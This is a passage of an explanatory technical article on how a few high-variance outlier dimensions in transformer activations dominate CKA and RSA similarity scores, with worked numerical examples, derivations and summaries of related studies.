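# How a few high-variance dimensions affect CKA and representational similarity analysis

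## What do CKA and RSA compute?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) measure how similar two neural representations are. The representations may come from layers of the same network, layers of different networks, or a network and a brain region. Both methods compare the two systems' responses to the same set of inputs and return a single number. RSA is widely used in neuroscience and CKA comes from machine learning, but they are mathematically similar.

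Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to get around a correspondence problem. A unit in a computer model has no obvious counterpart among the voxels of a brain scan (the small volumes in which a scanner measures activity), and one person's voxels do not line up with another's. RSA therefore makes a table for each system of how different its activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli, then compares the tables. CKA came from kernel methods, a branch of machine learning, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights, took a layer in one copy and looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the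 correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method.

Researchers now routinely apply these scores to language models. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses linear CKA to compare 11 measurement sites in every layer with one another. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares each layer before and after fine-tuning and reports that the later layers change most. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) averages linear CKA over all 91 pairs among 14 models, and *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) uses both CKA and RSA to compare brain regions with vision and language models. The reliability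 of such findings depends on how well the score reflects the whole representation.

### Activations as a table

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its values for a given token at a given layer are called activations.

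To compare layers, a researcher runs *n* inputs through the model, records one activation vector per input (or per token), and stacks the vectors as the rows of a representation matrix *X*. Each column of *X* is a dimension, which is one entry of the activation vector across all the inputs. Another layer or model gives a second matrix *Y*. Its rows must correspond to the same inputs in the same order, but it can have a different number of columns.

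The variance of a dimension is the average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two dimensions is the average product of their deviations. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. Principal components are directions in activation space. The first is the direction along which the inputs spread out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. A principal component can mix thousands of dimensions or nearly coincide with one.

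### Linear CKA

The computation begins with centering, which means subtracting from each column its own mean. The next step is to form the two Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Entry (*i*, *j*) of a Gram matrix is the inner product of rows *i* and *j*. It is large and positive when inputs *i* and *j* move the activations away from the average in the same direction, and negative when they move them in opposite directions. Both Gram matrices are *n* by *n* whatever the widths of the original tables, and this is what allows a comparison between layers of different sizes. Linear CKA is their normalized inner product:

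$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}$$

Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of the two matrices, and $\|K\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *K*. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

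The numerator divided by $(n-1)^2$ is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows with the overall size of the activations, and CKA divides that size out. With few inputs and many dimensions, the plain estimate is too high, which is why debiased versions exist. Other kernels, meaning other ways of scoring the similarity of two rows, can replace the inner product. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with a Gaussian kernel in most of their experiments and made the linear kernel their default.

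An equivalent formula works on columns instead of rows:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Up to a factor of *n* − 1, $Y^\top X$ is the cross-covariance matrix, which contains the covariance of every dimension of *Y* with every dimension of *X*. The numerator is therefore a sum of squared covariances over all pairs of dimensions. These are covariances rather than correlations because the formula never divides a dimension by its own standard deviation.

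The example below has four inputs and two dimensions in each representation, so it can be worked by hand. Each cell gives the raw activation and then its centered value.

| Input | *X*, dimension 1 | *X*, dimension 2 | *Y*, dimension 1 | *Y*, dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 1 | 4 → 1 |
| 2 | 3 → 1 | 0 → −1 | 6 → 1 | 2 → −1 |
| 3 | 1 → −1 | 2 → 1 | 4 → −1 | 2 → −1 |
| 4 | 1 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 4 → −1 | 4 → 1 |

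Dimension 1 separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4 in both representations. Dimension 2 groups input 1 with input 3 in *X*, but with input 4 in *Y*.

The dot product of the centered columns for dimension 1 of *X* and dimension 1 of *Y* is 4, and the other three pairings give 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Within *X*, each dimension gives 4 with itself and 0 with the other, so $\|X^\top X\|_F = \sqrt{4^2+4^2} = \sqrt{32}$. *Y* gives the same norm, so the denominator is 32 and CKA is 16/32 = 0.5. The Gram matrices give the same result. Both have 2 along the diagonal, but their only other nonzero entries, all −2, are at pairs 1–4 and 2–3 in *K* and at 1–3 and 2–4 in *L*. Only the diagonals therefore contribute to the inner product, which is 4 × (2 × 2) = 16, and the squared entries of each matrix sum to 32. A score of one half seems fair for two representations that share one of their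 two equally strong distinctions.

### RSA

RSA starts with a choice of dissimilarity measure between two rows. Squared Euclidean distance sums the squared differences across dimensions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors, and correlation distance is 1 minus their Pearson correlation. Applying the chosen measure to every pair of inputs gives the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a symmetric table with zeros on its diagonal. The next step, as described in *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, is to put the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct entries of each RDM into a vector and compare the two vectors. Pearson correlation is a common choice. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) reports that the original RSA proposal used Spearman correlation, which keeps only the rank order of the entries.

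In the four-input case, the squared Euclidean distance in *X* is 8 for pairs 1–4 and 2–3 and 4 for all other pairs. In *Y*, it is 8 for pairs 1–3 and 2–4 and 4 for the others. The RSA score is the correlation between these two lists of six distances, which is −0.5 using either Pearson or Spearman, while the CKA for the same data was 0.5.

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) traces such disagreements to centering. A squared distance expands as $D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so subtracting row and column means from the RDM removes both and leaves −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The cosine between two RDMs centered this way is exactly linear CKA, because the −2 factors cancel. In the example it is 0.5. Pearson correlation subtracts only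 one overall mean from the list of distances, and a plain cosine between the raw RDMs subtracts nothing (it gives 0.83 here). Williams also gives a smaller example, with three inputs in two dimensions, where CKA is 0 and the uncentered cosine is about one third, the lowest value possible for three points in the plane.

A CKA of 0.6 is not equivalent to an RSA score of 0.6. The pattern across many comparisons tends to be more stable between the two measures than the values themselves. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Pearson-based RSA and CKA correlated at 0.91 across brain areas, and switching from Pearson to Spearman changed almost nothing (0.99). But CKA gave higher alignment than RSA did for lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower alignment for early visual cortex, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant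 components.

### What changes the score and what does not

Rotating either representation does not change linear CKA. If *Q* is a rotation matrix, then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Multiplying all of *X* by a constant also leaves CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. Both invariances also hold for RSA with squared Euclidean distance, and both are appropriate for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

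Multiplying a single dimension by a constant, however, can change both CKA and RSA. If dimension 1 in the example is made ten times larger in both *X* and *Y*, the product of the shared columns rises from 4 to 400, and CKA rises from 0.5 to 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. Dimension 2 still splits the inputs in unrelated ways in *X* and *Y*, as it did before. Pearson-based RSA goes from −0.5 to 0.9998, and the Spearman version goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Repeating a dimension works like enlarging it. With a second copy of the original dimension 1 on each side, the CKA of the example is 0.8. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the point about repetition in general form.

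Kornblith and colleagues intended this behavior. Any invertible linear map can be broken down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each dimension, and another rotation. A score that ignored both rotations and single-dimension rescaling would therefore ignore every invertible linear map, and they prove that such a score cannot distinguish any two representations whose centered tables have as many independent directions as there are inputs. A useful score therefore cannot have both invariances. They kept invariance to rotation, arguing that scale carries information because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and because gradient descent (the standard training procedure) learns along high-variance directions first.

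The theorem is about wide representations and few inputs, and it holds for any network. The empirical evidence is narrower, because the similar principal components and the 99.3% result both come from image classifiers. When Kornblith and colleagues ran the layer-matching test on transformers, every measure passed, and CKA with a Gaussian kernel and a form of CCA that ignores the scale of dimensions did slightly better than the others, including linear CKA. That was one small experiment on translation-era models, but it leaves open whether the highest-variance directions in a transformer should get as much weight as linear CKA gives them.

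The question matters because transformers do have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose activations are far larger or more variable than those of the others across many tokens. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from reports of coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though a strong feature should spread over many coordinates if the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Papers set different thresholds for calling a dimension an outlier. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) requires a variance at least five times the average, while *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) requires a median activation among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer.

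Using the median criterion, Macocco and colleagues found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight language models, which have 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions. Centering removes the part of an outlier that is constant across inputs, so an outlier affects CKA through its variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this variance on 2,048 token representations per model and found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the total on average, and as much as 17% in one model. If the variance were spread equally across a layer of 4,000 dimensions, each would hold 0.025%.

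## Why can one dimension outweigh hundreds of others?

Linear CKA weights each direction in activation space by the square of its variance. A dimension with 100 times the variance of the others counts 10,000 times as much as any one of them, so it outweighs hundreds of them combined. RSA with squared Euclidean distances weights dimensions in much the same way.

### CKA as a sum over principal components

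Splitting the CKA formula by principal component makes the squaring visible. For component *i* of *X*, let $u_i$ be the list of the inputs' positions along that component, rescaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the component times *n* − 1, which is an eigenvalue of the Gram matrix *K*. Let $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the corresponding list and eigenvalue for component *j* of *Y*. The Gram matrices are then sums over components:

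$$K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad L=\sum_j \mu_j\,w_jw_j^\top$$

The inner product of $u_iu_i^\top$ and $w_jw_j^\top$ is $\langle u_i,w_j\rangle^2$. Within one representation the lists are at right angles to one another, so the squared entries of *K* sum to $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Putting these into the definition gives a formula that Kornblith and colleagues used to compare CKA with CCA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,w_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

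Because the lists are centered and have length 1, $\langle u_i,w_j\rangle$ is the Pearson correlation, across inputs, between component *i* of *X* and component *j* of *Y*. CKA is therefore a sum of squared correlations over all pairs of components, each weighted by the product of the pair's two eigenvalues. In the four-input example, every eigenvalue is 4 and only one pair of components correlates, so the sum is 16 and the score is again 16/32 = 0.5.

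Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, move CKA's denominator inside the sum, so that each eigenvalue appears as $a_i=\lambda_i/\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$. When a representation is compared with itself, component *i* contributes $a_i^2=\lambda_i^2/\sum_k\lambda_k^2$ to the total score of 1, which is a natural definition of the component's weight. Doubling a component's standard deviation multiplies its variance by 4 and its squared variance by 16.

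As the first component's share of the weight approaches 1 in both representations, every other term in the sum vanishes and CKA tends to $\langle u_1,w_1\rangle^2$, the squared cosine between the two first components. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) and *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) both use this limit to explain why long runs of layers in large image classifiers look almost identical under CKA. Both require the fraction of variance explained by the first component to approach 1, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Only the component's share of the summed *squared* eigenvalues has to approach 1, and a component can have most of that sum while explaining a small part of the variance.

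### An example with 768 dimensions

Suppose a layer has 768 independent dimensions, the same number as a layer of BERT base, an early transformer language model. Of these, 767 have a variance of 1, and the last has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. Because the dimensions are independent, each can serve as a principal component. The outlier has 100/867 of the variance, or 11.5%. The squared variances sum to 10,000 + 767, so the outlier's CKA weight is 10,000/10,767, or 92.9%. Each ordinary dimension has 0.12% of the variance and 0.009% of the weight.

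The weight rises steeply with the size of the outlier:

| Standard deviation of the outlier | Share of variance | CKA weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 44.9% |
| 10 | 11.5% | 92.9% |
| 20 | 34.3% | 99.5% |

The outlier reaches half the weight at a standard deviation of about 5.3, where it accounts for only 3.5% of the variance. This threshold grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so widening the layer does little to reduce the outlier's influence. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 8, and the outlier then accounts for 1.5% of the variance.

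The example can also be described by its participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions equal to the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This ratio would be 768 if all variances were equal, but the single outlier lowers it to about 70. A component's CKA weight is the square of its share of the variance, multiplied by the participation ratio. For the outlier, that is 0.115² × 70, or about 0.93.

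The example gives the outlier the largest possible weight for its share of the variance, because the other 767 dimensions have equal variances, which minimizes their sum of squares for a given total. In a real layer the remaining variance is uneven, so an outlier with 11.5% of the total would get less than 92.9% of the weight. *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses a synthetic representation whose components have standard deviations in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its first component gets a similar share of the weight, about 92%, but has about 61% of the variance. Deleting that component lowered the CKA between the modified and original representations to 0.273, and deleting the top five lowered it to 0.043.

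The values in the 768-dimension example are population values, the limits that the scores approach as the number of inputs grows while the width stays fixed. A finite sample adds the upward bias mentioned earlier, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes. With 1,000 inputs, the squared covariances between 767 ordinary dimensions in one layer and 767 unrelated ones in another would sum to about 767²/1,000 = 588 by chance, although the population value is zero. Sampling dimensions instead of inputs biases CKA downward, as Kang and colleagues show for cases where neuroscientists can record only some of a brain region's neurons. This problem does not arise for a language model if researchers record every dimension.

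### The same weighting in RSA

With squared Euclidean distance, each entry of an RDM is a sum over dimensions of the squared difference between two inputs. If a dimension is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between two random inputs has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the square of that difference has variance $8\sigma^4$. Each dimension therefore contributes to the variance of the RDM entries in proportion to its squared variance. In the example, the outlier contributes 80,000 and the other 767 dimensions together contribute 6,136, so the split is again 92.9% to 7.1%. Pearson correlation compares how the entries of two RDMs vary, so Pearson-based RSA weights dimensions the same way linear CKA does. If the two representations are jointly Gaussian, the two scores have the same population value.

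Heavy tails further increase an outlier dimension's weight in RSA. A dimension with variance $\sigma^2$ and kurtosis $\kappa$, a measure of how much of its variance comes from rare extreme values, contributes $2(\kappa+1)\sigma^4$ to the RDM. A dimension with a kurtosis of 19 would therefore contribute five times as much as a Gaussian dimension ($\kappa=3$) with the same variance, while its population weight in CKA would be the same.

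The centered form of RSA described earlier, with squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison, is equivalent to linear CKA without any Gaussian assumption. Williams (2024) pointed this out in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, and the 2025 paper by Williams also covers nonlinear kernels. For example, CKA with a Gaussian kernel corresponds to centered RSA on distances that level off when inputs are far apart. The proof does not cover rank-based comparisons such as Spearman correlation.

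Without centering, CKA and RSA can give very different scores. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted synthetic data to reach chosen values of two similarity scores at once. CKA and RSA with uncentered Euclidean RDMs were mostly independent, whether the RDMs were compared by cosine similarity or correlation. With centered RDMs and cosine similarity, the two scores coincided. These experiments were designed to find extreme cases, so they do not conflict with the close agreement that brain studies report on natural data.

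Many studies use cosine or correlation distance instead. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses correlation distance. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between rows after each row has been divided by its length. Inputs with an extreme value in the outlier dimension have longer rows, so the division shrinks them more. In the 768-dimension example, this effect is small because the other 767 dimensions account for most of a typical row's length. The outlier still causes about 90% of the variation in cosine distance, down from 92.9%. Correlation distance also subtracts each row's mean across dimensions, which makes almost no difference here because one value in 768 barely moves the mean.

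Cosine distance, unlike Euclidean distance, also depends on each dimension's average value. If an outlier dimension has a large value that is nearly the same for every input, it pulls all the cosines toward 1 and shrinks the differences due to the other dimensions. Centering each dimension before computing cosine distances can therefore change the results a great deal.

### What happens when noise replaces one component

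Cloos and colleagues measured how much individual principal components of a dataset affect similarity scores. They replaced the positions along component *k* with Gaussian noise of the same variance, then computed the similarity between the original and modified datasets.

For comparison they used normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a relative of CKA with a different matrix norm:

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}$$

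The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares, which is why large components get extra weight. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) showed that NBS is essentially identical to Procrustes shape distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points onto another as closely as possible. The arccosine of NBS is the Procrustes distance expressed as an angle.

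The noise leaves the variances, and so both denominators, unchanged. With many inputs, random noise has almost no correlation with any component, so the only change in the numerator is the loss of component *k*'s own term. If $\tilde X_k$ is the modified dataset, the scores are approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

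Noise in a component lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance and NBS in proportion to the variance itself. Noise in one ordinary dimension of the 768-dimension example would lower CKA by 0.00009 and NBS by 0.0012.

Cloos and colleagues applied the perturbation to five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, including prefrontal, motor and visual areas, and the measured scores closely followed the quadratic and linear curves that the formulas predicted. They also tested a rescaled version of the Procrustes angle that equals 1 for perfect similarity. It was more sensitive than NBS to the smallest components because the arccosine is very steep near 1.

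### What a high score can miss

Giving low-variance components little weight is a problem only if they carry information of interest. To test whether they do, Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to one of the monkey datasets. At each stage they trained a decoder on the synthetic data to recover an experimental variable, such as reach direction or whether the monkey was supposed to attend to color or motion.

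Synthetic data optimized for CKA acquired the target's components roughly in order of variance, from highest to lowest. In a two-component test, the lower-variance component appeared only at a much higher score under CKA than under the Procrustes measure, but the two measures behaved alike when the components had equal variance. For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, the synthetic data reached a CKA near 1 while a decoder still recovered less about the monkey's task from them than from the real recordings. The same happened with unregularized linear regression, so this weakness is not unique to CKA.

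Replacing the neural recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same component variances gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the variances are the main cause. But the experiment shows what is possible when a score is high, and trained networks are not produced by maximizing CKA. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not separate the effects of the similarity measure from those of the optimizer.

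Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) provided earlier evidence from language models in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT base, starting with the lowest-variance ones, and compared the reduced layer with the original. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, judged the sentiment of movie reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for chance.

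| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CKA distance exceeded the threshold only when about 23 of the 768 components remained, and by then the probe had lost most of its advantage over chance. The weighting formula predicts this kind of insensitivity. In the 768-dimension example, deleting all 767 ordinary dimensions would leave a CKA of √0.929, or 0.96, with the original. But the 97% figure also depends on the threshold. If models from different seeds differ a lot in their largest components, the CKA threshold is high, and more components can be deleted before the distance exceeds it.

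In a broader test, Ding and colleagues measured how well each distance tracked differences in probe accuracy. Across BERT models with different seeds and different numbers of deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. When they varied seed and layer depth instead, CKA did best on the same sentiment task, with 0.91 against 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. These numbers are mainly of historical interest, because the models are small by current standards and the study did not isolate outlier dimensions. Still, they show that giving low-variance components little weight has benefits as well as costs.

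### The case for weighting by variance

Besides their arguments about training and random seeds, Kornblith and colleagues argued that small-variance directions should count for less because Euclidean distances between inputs depend mostly on large components. These distances are useful in practice, for example in image-generation methods that use them to judge whether two pictures look alike. CCA weights every component equally, so two networks that agree only in their largest components get the same score as two that agree only in their smallest.

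When two image classifiers were trained on the same ten categories from different seeds, their Gram matrices acted similarly only on the components with the largest eigenvalues. The next-to-last layer had about ten such components, matching the number of categories. High variance was therefore a good guide to what those networks shared. The BERT experiments provide some further support. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network, which suggests that the measure gives too much weight to low-variance components full of seed-specific noise.

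This defense supports giving less weight to small components, but it doesn't establish how much less. NBS also favors high-variance components, but without squaring the variances, and Kornblith and colleagues wrote that other weightings might be more appropriate in some settings. Their evidence involves about ten components that correspond to categories the networks had learned to separate, so it doesn't establish that a single coordinate should get most of the weight. *Contravariance Theory* gives a reason for doubt, proving that two representations can match exactly, under a definition that ignores the scale of each feature, and still not have a high linear CKA.

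*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) offers a different justification, based on what a linear decoder can read out. Suppose we fit a decoder's weights on *X* so that its output aligns with a target *z*, which has one number per input, subject to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The optimal weights are proportional to $X^\top z$, so the output is proportional to $XX^\top z = Kz$. A decoder for the same target on *Y* produces an output proportional to $Lz$. The inner product of the two outputs measures how well the decoders agree, and its average over random targets is proportional to $\langle K,L\rangle$, the numerator of CKA. Normalizing this average gives exactly linear CKA.

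The squared variances enter through the decoder. Multiplying *z* by *K* scales the part of the target that lies along component *i* by $\lambda_i$, because a high-variance direction yields a large output for small weights. In the 768-dimension example, the decoder amplifies the outlier's part of the target 100 times as much as the part along an ordinary dimension. Harvey and colleagues show that penalizing the variance of the decoder's output, instead of the size of its weights, leads to CCA, where a component's variance has no effect.

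The result also assumes that the targets being averaged over are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, like random labels. Real tasks are more structured, and a particular one may depend on a low-variance direction that contributes almost nothing to the average. Two decoders can therefore disagree on that task even when CKA is high. The paper also gives the best and worst agreement over all unit-length targets, which are, up to scaling, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(KL+LK)$.

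In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite the decoding result but use linear CKA only to describe the overall geometry of a model's activations, and they warn against treating it as a direct proxy for task equivalence. To compare function, they train a linear probe on one model's activations and test it on the other's.

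## When does an outlier raise the score, and when does it lower it?

An outlier dimension raises CKA if the two representations share it and lowers CKA if they do not. They share an outlier if it rises and falls on the same inputs in both representations and is about equally large in both. Three versions of the 768-dimension example show how much the score can change.

### Three cases

The scores below are population values. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) writes the column formula for this case as the squared norm of the cross-covariance matrix divided by the product of the norms of the two layers' own covariance matrices.

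A layer in the example has 767 ordinary dimensions with variance 1 and one outlier with variance 100, all independent. The norm of its covariance matrix is therefore $\sqrt{100^2+767}=\sqrt{10{,}767}$, or about 103.8.

Suppose that two such layers have the same outlier and are otherwise unrelated. The only nonzero covariance between them is the outlier's, which is 100, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{10{,}767}\,\sqrt{10{,}767}}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}767}\approx 0.93$$

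The score suggests near-identical layers, although 767 of their 768 dimensions have nothing in common. Without the outlier it would be 0.

Now suppose that the 767 ordinary dimensions are identical in both layers, but each layer has its own outlier, with equal variance and no correlation between the two. The nonzero covariances are 767 ones, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{767}{10{,}767}\approx 0.07$$

Without the outliers, this score would be 1.

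The score can also drop when nothing in the two layers is unrelated. Let the first layer have 768 dimensions of variance 1, and let the second be an exact copy except that one dimension is ten times larger. That dimension has variance 100 in the second layer and a covariance of 10 with its original. The numerator is then 767 + 10² = 867, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{867}{\sqrt{768}\,\sqrt{10{,}767}}=\frac{867}{2{,}876}\approx 0.30$$

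Every dimension still correlates perfectly with its counterpart, and a linear decoder could undo the change by dividing one weight by ten. Smaller changes of scale do much less damage:

| Factor by which one dimension grows | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.05 |

As the factor increases, the score approaches 1/√768, or 0.036. If scale carries information, as Kornblith and colleagues argued, some drop is appropriate, but a drop to 0.30 is harder to defend when 767 dimensions have not changed.

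*Contravariance Theory* gives a related example in which the score approaches 0. An invertible linear map links two representations, and the next layer computes identical outputs from both. Their CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, where *M* can be arbitrarily large. Two dimensions with variances *M* and 1 in one representation, and 1 and *M* in the other, produce this value. With *M* = 100, the score is 0.02.

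If the activations are jointly Gaussian, Pearson-based RSA on squared Euclidean distances gives the same scores in all of these cases.

### A rule for the direction of the effect

Real outliers are usually neither identical nor unrelated across layers. Suppose an outlier has correlation *r* with its counterpart and no correlation with any other dimension. Let $w_X$ and $w_Y$ be its CKA weights in the two representations. The covariance formula then splits into two parts:

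$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{w_Xw_Y}\;r^2+\sqrt{(1-w_X)(1-w_Y)}\;\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$ is the score for all the other dimensions. If the outlier has a weight of 0.93 in both layers, the formula reduces to a weighted average, $0.93\,r^2+0.07\,\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$. The outlier raises the score if $r^2$ is greater than $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$ and lowers it if $r^2$ is smaller.

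A strongly correlated outlier can therefore still lower the score. If the other dimensions have a CKA of 0.9 and the outlier correlates at 0.8, the overall score is 0.66. The score can also reveal very little about the other 767 dimensions. Regardless of how similar they are, the formula gives a score between 0.93 and 1 if the outlier is perfectly correlated, and between 0 and 0.07 if it is uncorrelated.

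When the two weights differ, the coefficients in the formula add up to less than 1, so the score is below 1 even if *r* and $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{rest}}$ are both 1. This happened with the enlarged dimension above, whose weight was 0.0013 in the first layer and 0.93 in the second. The coefficients were 0.03 and 0.27, which add up to the score of 0.30.

### Noise in one representation

An outlier can also be present in one representation and entirely absent from the other. Kutlu's analysis covers this case. Let *B* be the covariance matrix of a representation's signal and *W* the covariance matrix of added noise that is uncorrelated with the signal and with the other representation. The noise multiplies CKA by

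$$A=\frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B+W\|_F}$$

If two identical layers have 767 ordinary dimensions each, adding a noise dimension of variance 100 to one of them multiplies CKA by √767/√10,767, lowering it from 1 to 0.27. Adding an independent noise dimension of the same variance to the other layer multiplies CKA by the same factor again, lowering it to 0.07, which matches the result for two unrelated outliers.

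Kutlu derived and tested the factor for a different problem. Researchers often compare an image model with a language model by pairing each image with one caption. A caption describes only part of the scene, so its wording adds noise to the language model's representation. Averaging the representations of several captions divides the noise covariance by the number of captions, and the formula predicts how much CKA should rise. Kutlu estimated the signal and noise from two captions for each of 5,000 video clips, then predicted the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions with a mean absolute error of at most 0.004.

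The noise also changed how the language models ranked. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had higher alignment than every 7-billion-parameter model tested. After correction for noise, it ranked below the Pythia models on the video clips. Caption noise can be spread across many dimensions, so these results support the formula but do not show that outlier dimensions caused the change in ranking.

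Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, considered noise spread over many dimensions. They wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity to it. If they had measured similarity with CKA, a network could have reduced the penalty by keeping the reference solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with large, irrelevant activity.

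In their derivation, the reference network has *k* underlying variables, recorded over *P* inputs. The other network has the same *k* variables, rotated, plus many dimensions of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ grows, the shared variables' own contribution to the numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows with $\sigma^2$. CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$. With 10 variables and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.03, even though the noisy network contains an exact rotated copy of the reference network's representation.

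Even that remainder comes from chance correlations between the variables and the noise in a finite sample, and it would vanish with unlimited inputs. To avoid the loophole, Qian and Pehlevan instead penalized how well a linear regression on the new network's activity predicts the reference network's activity. This measure stays at 1 as long as the copy is present, no matter how much noise there is. Regression in the opposite direction has the same weakness as CKA, because the reference network's activity can't predict the noise.

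### When the outlier is an input

So far, the outliers have been columns of the representation matrix, but a few extreme rows can have a similar effect. The main theoretical result on extreme rows is a theorem in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022, published at ICLR 2023).

The theorem starts with a centered representation *X* and divides its inputs into two groups. The points in group *S*, which make up a fraction $\rho$ of the total, stay where they are. All other points move a distance *c* in one common direction, giving a new representation *Y*. As *c* grows without limit,

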